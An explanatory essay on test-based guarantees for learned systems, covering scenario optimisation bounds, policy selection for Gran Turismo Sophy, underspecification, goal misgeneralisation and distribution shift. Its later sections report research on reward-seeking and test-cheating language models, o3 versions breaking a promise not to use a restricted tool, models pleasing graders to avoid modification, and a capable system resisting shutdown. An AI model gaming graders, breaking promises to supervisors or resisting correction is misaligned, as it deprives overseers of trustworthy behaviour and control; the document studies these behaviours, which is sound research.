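| Failure rate to rule out | Solution fixed in advance, no failures | Solution optimised over 10 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 225 | 581 |
| 1% | 1,146 | 2,942 |
| 0.5% | 2,297 | 5,895 |
| 0.1% | 11,508 | 29,513 |

Optimising ten variables thus takes about 2.6 times as many scenarios as testing a fixed solution. High confidence requires comparatively few extra scenarios. Relaxing β from 10^-5 to 0.05 would reduce the 2,942 scenarios only to about 1,570, so researchers in this field usually set β at 10^-5 or lower.

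Campi and Garatti illustrate the theorem with 1,650 points drawn at random in a plane from an unknown distribution. They draw the strip with the smallest vertical width that contains all the points. The strip's three variables are its slope, height and width. With d = 3, N = 1,650 and ε = 0.01, the sum is about 10^-5, so the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution with 99.999% confidence. For the robot, each point could be a load and its stopping distance, and the strip would give the range of stopping distances to expect at each load.

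### Why the number of variables matters

A convex problem with d variables has at most d support constraints. With two variables, for example, the lowest point of a region bounded by straight lines is normally a corner where two lines meet, and removing any other line doesn't change the lowest point. Optimising over at most d of the scenarios would therefore have given the same solution. The remaining scenarios, at least N − d of them, act as tests that the solution passed.

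However, nobody specified those d scenarios in advance. There are C(N, d) ways to choose them, and each choice produces its own candidate solution. Applying the correction for K candidates gives a bound of C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d), which was the standard result before 2008. This bound requires 8,675 scenarios in the ten-variable case at 1%. For the strip, it is 48.4, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

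The 2008 proof uses symmetry to get a sharper result. If a problem always has exactly d support constraints, then every group of d scenarios among the m drawn is equally likely to be the supporting group, so the first d are the supporting group with probability 1/C(m, d). This happens when the solution computed from the first d alone also satisfies the other m − d. If that solution has violation probability α, it satisfies them with probability (1 − α)^(m−d). The average of (1 − α)^(m−d) over all draws must therefore equal 1/C(m, d) for every m from d upwards. The only distribution of α that satisfies all these equations is the one in which the probability of a value up to α is α^d. Adding up the contributions of all the groups then gives the formula in the theorem.

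The formula is exact for problems of this kind, including the strip. If a problem sometimes has fewer than d support constraints, the formula gives an upper bound instead. Campi and Garatti's example is finding the smallest circle that contains all the points. This problem also has three variables, but the circle is sometimes determined by only two points.

### Reading the risk from the solution

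Many practical problems have far fewer support constraints than variables, and for these the 2008 bound is too pessimistic. Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, base the bound on k, the number of support constraints the developers actually find, and call k the *complexity* of the solution. To find k, the developers can remove each scenario in turn, solve the problem again and see whether the solution changes.

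The number of support constraints, k, is informative because each one is a scenario that the solution would have failed if the developers had optimised without it. If they left out each of the N scenarios in turn and tested the resulting solution on it, the failure rate would be k/N. Garatti and Campi proved that k and the violation probability V vary together closely, whatever the operating distribution. Developers can therefore estimate V roughly from k, even though V can differ greatly between problems with the same number of variables.

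For an upper bound with confidence 1 − β, the developers find the number t between 0 and 1 that solves

(β/N) Σ C(m, k) t^(m−k) = C(N, k) t^(N−k), summed from m = k to N − 1

and the bound on V is 1 − t. With 2,942 scenarios and β = 10^-5, it comes to 0.75% if there are three support constraints and 1.2% if there are ten. The 2008 theorem gives 1% in both cases for a ten-variable problem. Waiting to see the solution costs a little when it turns out to be complex and gains more when it turns out to be simple.

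A robot has to meet several requirements, such as avoiding collisions, obeying a speed limit and arriving on time, and the developers may have different data for each. They could bound the chance of breaking each requirement separately and add up the bounds, but the total soon becomes too large to be useful. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Falsone and colleagues, 2026) treats the risks together instead. This excludes combinations in which every requirement is at its worst at once, and the bound on the chance of breaking any of them remains informative even as the number of requirements grows without limit.

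Developers no longer have to program these calculations themselves. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that takes a convex problem and a data file, solves the problem, counts the support constraints and reports the bound. It can also report a lower bound on V, which requires the set of support constraints to be unique. The tool checks the data for violations of this condition, but it cannot check scenarios that nobody has drawn, so the user has to judge whether the lower bound applies.

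### Non-convex problems, large models and dependent data

Problems with on/off decisions are not convex, and neither is training a neural network. In such problems, a scenario can matter even if the solution is far from violating it, because removing the scenario may let the optimiser find a better solution far from the current one. The number of support constraints can then be as high as N. *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case*, a 2019 paper, concludes that very little can be said in advance about non-convex problems in general.

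An early suggestion was that the only difficulty with non-convex problems is limiting the number of support constraints. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) points out that the main proofs use convexity only for this purpose, so the results should carry over wherever someone can establish a limit by other means. That argument also assumes that the set of support constraints is unique. Garatti and Campi (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, show that it usually isn't unique in non-convex problems. They then prove that the upper bound based on k still holds, completing an approach that Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) had begun. The lower bound does not carry over, and the 2008 formula no longer holds in general.

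The remaining obstacle is computation time. In *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026) scheduled four power generators over a day, using Spanish electricity demand records from 2014 to 2024. The problem had 480 variables, 384 of them on/off choices. Finding the support constraints by removing days one at a time took 4 hours and 33 minutes on average. But demand enters this problem only as a minimum output for each hour, so only days with the highest demand in at least one of the 24 hours can matter. Finding those days took half a millisecond and gave a bound almost as tight.

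The guarantee in the power study was modest. With about 360 days of data per schedule, the bound computed in advance is about 15% at β = 10^-6.

Very large models are harder because, under the convex theory, the number of scenarios grows in proportion to the number of variables. A billion variables would need about 100 billion scenarios for ε = 1%, even if the problem were convex. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) derives bounds that do not depend explicitly on the number of variables. Bounds based on k also avoid this dependence, and *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) applies them to support vector machines, a type of classifier that depends only on some of its training examples. Standard neural-network training, however, adjusts the weights slightly in response to almost every example, even those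 the network already handles correctly. Removing any one of these examples changes the solution, so k is close to N and the bound is close to 100%.

All these results also assume that the scenarios are independent and come from one fixed distribution. Gallo and colleagues optimised separately for three-month periods because demand changes with the seasons, but a hot Tuesday still makes a hot Wednesday more likely. Measurements from a single robot trip are even more closely linked. *Uniform error bounds for quantized dynamical models* (2026) describes how to recover guarantees for such data if the influence of earlier measurements fades over time. The effective sample is then smaller, much as it was for the groups of similar street layouts in the previous section.

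### Held-out scenarios

Developers can avoid most of these difficulties by setting some scenarios aside before training and using them only to test the finished policy. The policy then doesn't depend on those scenarios, so the zero-failure bound applies whether or not the problem is convex and however many parameters the policy has. Ruling out a 1% failure rate at β = 10^-5 takes 1,146 trips without a failure. If the developers use the same held-out set to choose among ten finalists, the correction for K candidates raises the number only to about 1,380.

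Scenarios set aside for testing cannot be used to improve the policy, which matters most when they are hard to obtain, as recordings of real emergencies are. The scenario approach avoids this loss by using every scenario both to optimise and to certify. If a held-out test allows no failures, it may reject a policy whose overall failure rate is within the limit, so developers may need a larger test set that allows some failures.

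A held-out set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a policy fails the test and the developers retrain it and test again, the new policy depends on the earlier result, so the held-out scenarios have started to influence training. How quickly the set loses reliability depends on how much the developers learn from each test. The K-candidate formula can give the worst case, for example when they allow themselves up to five attempts and want to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence.

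If they learn only whether each policy passed, and stop at the first pass, there are only five policies they could test: the first, the one they would try after one failure, and so on. K is then 5, and they need about 460 scenarios, instead of 300 for a single attempt. If they also learn how many scenarios each policy failed, every possible count could lead them to a different next policy. K can then be as large as N^4, and they need about 3,570 scenarios.

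If developers learn *which* scenarios the policy failed, a single test has up to 2^N possible results. The formula then requires N to be at least 69 times itself, which is impossible, so they can no longer use the set to certify the next policy. Real developers don't tailor policies to the results this thoroughly, and the actual distortion may be small, but they can't tell from the same scenarios. They need to see individual failures to fix them, so they can use one set of scenarios for that and run the final test on another set, either held back or newly generated by a simulator.

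### Choosing a driver for Gran Turismo

Sony AI had to make this kind of selection for Gran Turismo Sophy, a neural network that drives in the racing game Gran Turismo. Training saves a new version of the network at regular intervals, and later versions are not always better. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports the success rate for one skill, overtaking from an opponent's slipstream, over a thousand rounds of training. The rate rose and fell even with the team's best training method, so the result depended on which version they kept.

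In July 2021, four copies of the chosen version of GT Sophy raced four of the world's best players on three tracks and lost 86 points to 70. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) describes what went wrong. GT Sophy's solo lap times were fast enough to catch the leaders, but it slowed down whenever another car was about 40 to 80 metres ahead. It had rarely met this situation in training, and the team's tests for choosing policies did not include it. GT Sophy also braked when a human driver overtook it on the final lap, because its training opponents had been too slow to catch up once they fell behind.

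The team reproduced both situations, changed the training and added the situations to the tests for selecting policies. In October the new version won by 104 to 52. The rematch used the same tracks, cars and human drivers, and the team had spent 111 days studying the first races, so the win is better evidence that the known weaknesses were gone than of how GT Sophy would cope with unfamiliar situations. The team had also enlarged the network and improved the training opponents, so it is unclear from the result how much the better selection tests contributed.

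Sony faced a larger selection problem when it released GT Sophy to the public for a limited time in February 2023. According to Sony AI's *RPOSST* (2023), the company had hundreds of good policies and had to choose one to race against hundreds of thousands of players, but it could not test each policy in every conceivable condition. Morrill, Walsh and colleagues developed a method for this problem, also called RPOSST, in *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023). It finds a few tests whose combined score comes close to the score on a much larger set.

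RPOSST starts with a table of results for a sample of policies on all the available tests. It then treats the choice of tests as a game between two players. One player picks a few tests and weights them. The opponent picks the policies, and the views about which tests matter most, that make the score on those tests most misleading. In Sony AI's illustration with five policies and five tests, a test of medium difficulty is a better choice than the hardest test if there is time for only one. The hardest test is attractive because only the best policy passes it, but it gives a score of −1 to a policy whose average over all five tests is 0.4, an error of 1.4. The medium test's largest error is 0.6.

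Morrill and colleagues tried RPOSST on 46 Gran Turismo policies that had raced against each other, treating each opponent as a test. RPOSST chose two opponents. One wins about half its races, and the other is weaker but separates the worst policies from the rest. Races against these two identified the same top three policies as races against all 46. RPOSST also predicted scores well for policies that the researchers had left out of the table. Over 100 random choices of which policies to leave out, it picked the same pair of opponents 90% of the time.

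The short test saves time but doesn't remove the selection effect. If 300 equally good policies each have a 50% chance of winning any race against some opponent, and each races it 20 times, the luckiest will probably win at least 16 races and look like an 80% winner. The short test is also meant to be reused as developers compare policies over months of work, and its guarantee depends on future policies resembling those in the original table. If developers keep whichever policies beat the same two opponents, they may end up with policies that are unusually good against those two and no better against anyone else.

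A final comparison of the leading candidates against new opponents would expose both problems, and such races are easy to run in a video game. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), the team ran automated tests on more than 1,000 PlayStations at once to prepare GT Sophy to become a permanent part of the game, where it can now drive over 500 cars.

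## Why solutions that pass the same tests can behave differently elsewhere

A policy that won by luck tends to lose its lead against new opponents. But a policy can also pass every tested scenario, and new ones of the same kind, without luck while following a different rule from the one its developers intended. The difference appears only in situations where the two rules lead to different actions, and the tests may not include any of these situations.

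Suppose the developers of the delivery robot want it to give way to people. In all their scenarios the people are walking, and the other things on the pavement are lamp posts, bins and parked bicycles. At least two rules fit:

| Situation | "Give way to people" | "Give way to anything that moves" |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking (tested) | Gives way | Gives way |
| Lamp post (tested) | Steers round it | Steers round it |
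| Person standing still (untested) | Gives way | Steers round them as if they were a post |
| Rolling ball (untested) | Steers round it | Gives way |

Testing more scenarios with walking people won't show how the rules differ, and held-out scenarios from the same source may not either. If the robot meets someone standing in its path on one trip in 10,000, a held-out set of 3,000 trips has a 74% chance of containing no such trip.

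### How training chooses between tied rules

Training has to return one rule, and when the scenarios don't decide which, some other feature of the process does. A model with two adjustable weights is enough to show this. Let the policy compute the score

w₁·m + w₂·s

and give way when the score is above 0.5. The motion signal m is 2 for anything that moves and 0 otherwise. The shape signal s is 1 for a person and 0 otherwise. Training should bring the score to 1 for a walking person and 0 for a lamp post. A lamp post scores 0 whatever the weights are, so the scenarios impose only one condition:

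2w₁ + w₂ = 1

One equation cannot determine two unknowns. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so here it moves w₁ twice as far as w₂. If both weights start at zero, they end at w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.2. A walking person then scores 1, of which 0.8 comes from motion, and a person standing still scores 0.2, so the robot does not give way. If the weights start at −0.3 and 0.6, they end at 0.1 and 0.8. A walking person still scores 1, but a person standing still scores 0.8, so the robot gives way.

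Both policies fit the scenarios perfectly. The starting weights and the scale of the motion signal determined which one the developers got, and nobody chose those weights or that scale with standing pedestrians in mind.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it could return many models with similar scores on held-out data from the training distribution. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data. To detect it, the researchers trained the same model repeatedly and changed only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. They did this for systems that classify images, read medical scans, process language and predict outcomes from health records. In every application they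 studied, the models scored alike on held-out data but diverged on *stress tests*, which probe a specific aspect of behaviour.

Their stress tests took several forms. A tester can compare results between subgroups, such as how often the robot gives way to wheelchair users and to people on foot. The tester can also change the data in a known way, perhaps by using a different camera. A third option is to alter one feature of a single input and see whether the output changes. Freezing a walking pedestrian in mid-step would be a test of this third kind, and would distinguish between the two rules in the table.

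Divergence between seeds matters because it rules out a more familiar cause of defects, training data that reward a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink did predict the diagnosis in those data, so any model trained to the best possible score would use it, and retraining would reproduce the defect. If retraining with a new seed produces a different defect, the data probably allowed a better model, and developers can look for it without giving up accuracy on held-out data.

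However, runs with different seeds can all produce solutions with the same fault. In the two-weight example, every run that starts close to zero ends with weights close to 0.4 and 0.2, so a hundred such runs would produce a hundred robots that fail to give way to someone standing still.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small language model 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, and let it set its own reward for each answer. The results ranged from a model that claimed human-like feelings to one that wrote hyphenated word salad. This is an extreme case, because training without an outside standard for a good answer constrained the models far less than usual.

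### Keeping the skill and losing the aim

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known demonstration of this in a trained agent. The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and getting to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

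In another of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. In training there were more chests than keys, so picking up a key always helped. In test levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues an aim that only coincided with the intended one during training. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, distinguishes it from ordinary failure, in which a system stops working. If the delivery robot judders to a halt on a cobbled street, it has lost competence, but if it moves smoothly past a standing child ten centimetres away, it is still competent but is following the wrong rule. Mikulik considers goal misgeneralisation more dangerous in general, because a capable enough system could use its abilities to prevent people from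 shutting it down. For some systems, total confusion in a new situation might be preferable.

That preference depends on the setting, because a robot that freezes on a tram line is also dangerous. The distinction still affects how to read a test, because a stalled agent and a misdirected one look equally bad on a single score for "performance in new conditions". More skill can also make the misdirected one worse. Mikulik acknowledged that nobody had an obvious way to measure skill and aim separately. A commenter on the note suggested inferring the agent's aim from its behaviour in new conditions, training a fresh system to pursue that aim equally well, and counting the training steps it needs. More steps would mean that the original agent had kept more of its skill.

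In CoinRun, the researchers could easily tell which aim the agent had learned, because they could see where it was heading and had only two plausible aims to consider. There are far more rules that a language model might have learned.

### The argument that no finite set of tests is enough

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the general problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Every emerald examined so far has been green. Goodman defined a new word, *grue*, which describes anything that is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before that date. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. The same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

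Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial, with a date built into its definition, only because of the vocabulary we start with. Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the artificial word, because it means grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman's own solution was that people rightly prefer "green" because they have long used it in successful predictions, which is a fact about the history of their language and not about emeralds.

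Marcus Arvan (2025), in *"Interpretability" and "Alignment" Are Fool's Errands*, applies similar reasoning to large language models. In outline, the argument goes:

1. A language model could have learned any of an enormous number of rules for turning inputs into outputs.
2. For any finite set of tests, many of those rules agree with the intended rule on every test and depart from it elsewhere.
3. Researchers can run only finitely many tests, and they cannot reproduce every future condition, such as one in which the model really does control a power grid.
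4. A perfect test record is therefore equally good evidence for the intended rule and for rules that will later cause harm.
5. So no amount of testing can show that the model has learned the intended rule.

Arvan extends this argument to interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, because researchers also check their interpretations of those workings against a finite set of observations. Arvan concludes that society will have to control such systems with incentives and deterrents, much as it does people.

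The first two premises are hard to dispute, and they don't require infinitely many rules. A billion-parameter network has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, far more than the 2^(1 million) possible results of a million pass/fail tests. Many settings behave identically, but that still leaves many different rules that could pass every test. Premise 4 also holds if it means that the test results support these rules equally. But it doesn't follow that the rules are equally likely, or that developers can learn nothing about future failures from a perfect record.

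### What training favours and what a bound covers

If rules A and B both predict a perfect record, Bayes' theorem gives

P(A | record) / P(B | record) = P(A) / P(B)

The tests don't change the odds between the two rules, but one rule may have been much more likely than the other to begin with. Neural networks trained in the usual way strongly favour some rules over others. A large network has enough parameters to memorise its training examples and respond at random to everything else, yet trained networks usually do well on new examples of the same kind. To follow a rule with an arbitrary exception ("give way to people until 2030, then stop"), a network also has to store the exception in its weights, and nothing in training pushes it to do so.

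As a rough estimate, if each extra yes/no choice needed to describe a rule halves its initial probability, a rule with an exception that takes 20 such choices to describe starts out about a million times less likely than the same rule without it. But there are also about a million different exceptions of that length, so the low probability of any particular one doesn't show that the learned rule has no exceptions.

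Simplicity can also favour the wrong rule. "Run to the right" is simpler than "find the coin wherever it is", and motion may be easier to detect than the human shape, which varies with clothes and posture. Goodman's point about vocabulary also applies, because a rule that is simple in terms of a network's internal features may look bizarre to a person. Considering what training favours therefore rules out most grue-like rules but leaves the plausible shortcuts.

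Statistical bounds don't depend on which rule the network learned. If the robot makes 2,995 trips without a failure, the result supports the same 0.1% bound on V whether the robot gives way to people, to moving things or to something nobody has a word for. The bounds for optimised solutions don't depend on the learned rule either, provided their conditions hold. Arvan's argument doesn't affect these bounds, because a claim about how often the robot fails is weaker than a claim about what it has learned.

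A solution can satisfy the weaker claim and still follow the wrong rule. If the robot that gives way only to moving things fails on one trip in 10,000, it is well within the 0.1% bound, but a fleet that makes a million trips a year will have about 100 such failures. The bound also applies only to the distribution that the test trips came from. A policy that changes its behaviour in 2030 has a violation probability of zero on trips drawn in 2026. A language model that would misbehave only with control of a power grid also has a violation probability of zero on tests that never give it that control or a convincing imitation of it.

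Together, the two replies leave open one possibility, that a rule could be simple enough for training to favour, match the intended rule throughout the tested distribution, and still differ from it outside that distribution.

### Adding variety to the training scenarios

The usual remedy is to widen the training set until the wrong rules stop earning rewards. OpenAI researchers measured its effect in games with program-generated levels, which let them vary the number of training levels freely. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels of CoinRun. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and some gap remained even at 16,000. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*,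 extended the work to Procgen, a set of 16 games, where closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels.

In the standard version of CoinRun, the coin is at the right-hand end of every level. An agent could train on a million levels and score perfectly on new ones, yet have learned to run right rather than to get the coin. The experiments measured whether agents could handle new arrangements of obstacles, and training on more levels clearly helps with that. Distinguishing the two aims requires levels with the coin in different places. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just a few per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

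Variety therefore helps when it includes situations where the rival rules disagree, so someone has to think of the rivals first or vary enough features to hit on the right one by chance. Training on a wide range of good behaviour might also improve behaviour in untrained areas. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce an OpenAI result of this sort by using reinforcement learning to train open models on scenarios designed to encourage traits such as truthfulness. After about 51,000 sampled answers, one 20-billion-parameter model improved in subject areas left out of training and on separate alignment tests. It was also better at resisting prompts that pushed it to adopt a bad persona. The method worked much less well on two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial training data were not good enough for those models, which also had less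 room to improve.

One rival rule, reward-seeking, is harder to distinguish from the intended rule by adding scenarios. During reinforcement learning, a *grader*, usually an automated process, scores each of the model's outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A small driving network has no beliefs about its grader, but a language model may, because it has read a great deal about how developers train language models.

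Moving the coin works because an agent that runs to the right then misses the reward. No similar change works against reward-seeking, because every new training scenario comes with a grader, and a model that predicts the grader correctly gets full marks. If the grader makes a mistake, the reward-seeking model scores higher than one that does what the developers intended.

More variety could make this rule *more* likely. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, explores this possibility with a simplified mathematical model. On each attempt, the simulated model either reasons about the grader or uses a skill specific to the task. The approach that earns more reward becomes more common, and each approach improves with practice. What the model learns on one task partly carries over to similar tasks. If reasoning about the grader gives an initial advantage and transfers at least as well as the specific skills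 do, it takes over once the tasks are varied enough. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more tasks this takes, and each tenfold drop in its initial frequency multiplies the number needed by a roughly constant factor.

The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. One is that improving a specific skill never makes reasoning about the grader more effective. One commenter objected that broad usefulness isn't unique to reward-seeking, since arithmetic also helps with many tasks. I think that objection is right and limits the conclusion.

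 Varied training should favour broadly useful habits of every kind, including careful reasoning and checking one's work.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, formalises this line of thought with a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it in experiments on language models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Simple arithmetic helps explain why. Spreading a million attempts over 10,000 tasks instead of 100 cuts the attempts at each task from 10,000 to 100. A skill that works on one task then gets a hundredth of the practice, while a strategy that works on all of them still gets a million attempts.

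### Measuring reward-seeking

Since a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can behave identically in training, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbook passages. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain feature of computer code and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks. Their companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

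grader gap = rate(grader prefers f, other prefers not-f) − rate(grader prefers not-f, other prefers f)

where "rate" is how often the code has feature f. If 70% of the first copy's programs have the feature and 20% of the second's do, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The opposing authority is there because a model that read only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it, or might simply have the feature on its mind. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a capable model that reads such a claim in a prompt may suspect a test.

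They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more obedient to any authority in the documents.

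A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Saved version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

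Each figure comes from about 300 runs, so chance cannot explain the difference between the two gaps. The individual percentages are less informative, because reading either set of documents made the early version break fewer promises, probably by drawing attention to honesty in general.

The researchers also tried the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. The gap was 86 points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. A second cheating model, whose tendency to cheat was weaker, showed a much smaller change.

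These results come from one company's training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same effect. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking that this method can detect. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which part of o3's training caused the effect.

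The grader gap also groups together models that would behave differently elsewhere. One model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, while another might seek approval only to keep its developers from modifying it. Both would follow the grader in these experiments, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. But the second model would have no reason to please graders once they could no longer affect it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several such motivations are at least as plausible as a pure desire for reward, and that their risks differ. To tell the two models apart, researchers would need situations in which winning approval and avoiding modification require different actions.

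## What happens when real situations differ from the tested ones

The zero-failure bound, the correction for K candidates and the scenario theorem all put an upper limit on how often a solution fails in situations drawn from the same distribution as the tests. If the robot's developers recorded their 2,995 trips without a failure in Phoenix in June, the 0.1% bound applies to trips under those conditions. Ice and darkness are more common in Oslo in November, so the bound no longer applies as it stands. This is a *distribution shift*, a difference between how often situations occur in the tests and how often they occur in use. A bound can be extended to cover a shift only if someone can put an upper limit on the shift's size.

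### Two bounds on the effect of a shift

Let P(s) be how often situation s occurs in the tests and Q(s) how often it occurs in use. Let F be the set of situations in which the solution x fails. The violation probability of x is then P(F) in the tests and Q(F) in use.

One measure of the shift is the *total variation distance*, written δ here. It is the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any set of situations. F is one such set, so

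Q(F) ≤ P(F) + δ

A 2% shift can therefore raise a failure rate of 0.1% to 2.1%. The rate gets almost that high if 2% of real trips involve snow, the tests included none, and the robot fails in snow every time. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a shift causes the same additive loss in a guarantee about when an optimiser can safely stop.

The other measure is a ratio. Suppose that no situation is more than κ times as common in use as in the tests, so Q(s) ≤ κP(s) for every s. Adding this up over the situations in F gives

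Q(F) ≤ κP(F)

The two bounds can differ greatly for the same shift:

| Weather | Share of test trips | Share of real trips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 70% | 68% | 0.97 |
| Rain | 25% | 25% | 1.0 |
| Ice | 5% | 7% | 1.4 |

Here δ is 2%. If trips in each kind of weather are otherwise unchanged, κ is 1.4, and the ratio bound limits the failure rate to 0.14%, compared with 2.1% for the additive bound. A robot that fails on 0.1% of all test trips can fail on at most 2% of the icy ones, so slightly more ice can raise the failure rate only slightly. The additive bound is higher because it allows for the robot failing on every one of the extra icy trips. But if the tests included no snow at all, κ is infinite and only the additive bound is useful.

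The bounds also differ in how far more testing can lower them. With κ = 5, the developers can still use the multiplicative bound to support a 0.1% failure rate in use by showing a 0.02% rate in the tests, which takes about 15,000 trips without a failure. With δ = 2%, the additive bound never falls below 2%, however many trips they run.

### Why the tests do not reveal the size of the shift

Test trips give information about P, but δ and κ also depend on Q. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the user to already know a limit on the shift.

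Recording real trips helps, but ruling out new kinds of situation with a combined frequency of 0.1% takes 2,995 of them, by the same arithmetic as for failures. With that many, the developers could judge the robot's behaviour on the real trips directly and wouldn't need δ. The ratio κ is even harder to establish, because a one-in-a-million situation could become a hundred times as common and still not appear in either set of trips.

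The change in failure rate gives a lower limit on δ. If the rate rises from 0.1% in the tests to 1.1% in use, δ must be at least 1%. If it stays at 0.1%, δ could still be large, because the frequencies may have changed only among situations this robot handles well.

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) points out that more precise bounds are more sensitive to differences between simulation and reality. Suppose a robot fails on 0.5% of simulated trips and 0.6% of real ones. Five failures in 1,000 simulated trips give an upper bound of 1.05% on the failure rate, which happens to hold for real trips too. With 5,000 failures in a million simulated trips, the bound tightens to 0.51%, which is below the real failure rate.

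Developers can also create a shift deliberately by concentrating their tests on situations where the robot nearly fails. This reveals its weaknesses, but the measured failure rate no longer describes ordinary use. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) searches for failures with one distribution and draws certification samples from another, which a "deployment contract" sets out in advance.

### How far scores have moved

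In 2019, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new photographs, although their ranking stayed much the same. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the drop to noise in the selection step, which had let in harder photographs than intended. After they corrected for this, about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A small difference in how people choose test cases can therefore greatly change the score.

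Researchers in *domain generalisation* try to prevent such losses by training a model on several environments, such as photographs and paintings. They then test it on an environment left out of training, such as sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared methods specialised for this task with ordinary training on seven datasets, under the same conditions. None beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

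In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that route requests to a virtual assistant and act only when they are confident enough. The classifiers were meant to be correct on at least 90% of the requests they acted on. In the data used for certification, 6.25% of requests were outside the assistant's range. When the researchers raised that share to 30%, the classifiers were correct on only 75.3% of the requests they acted on.

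Reweighting the old data by the exact new frequencies restored this figure to 93.5%, but the system then acted on only 45.5% of requests. With estimated frequencies, it acted on 68.7% of requests, but only 86.7% of those actions were correct, which is below the target.

Priye and colleagues also changed how often the classifier was right without changing the mix of requests. Reweighting cannot correct this kind of shift because the inputs look the same as before. The robot would face it if its brake pads wore down while its camera images stayed the same. At a severity of 5%, newly labelled data let the system meet its target again, but it acted on only about half of the requests. At 10%, it could not certify any requests. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% shift within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

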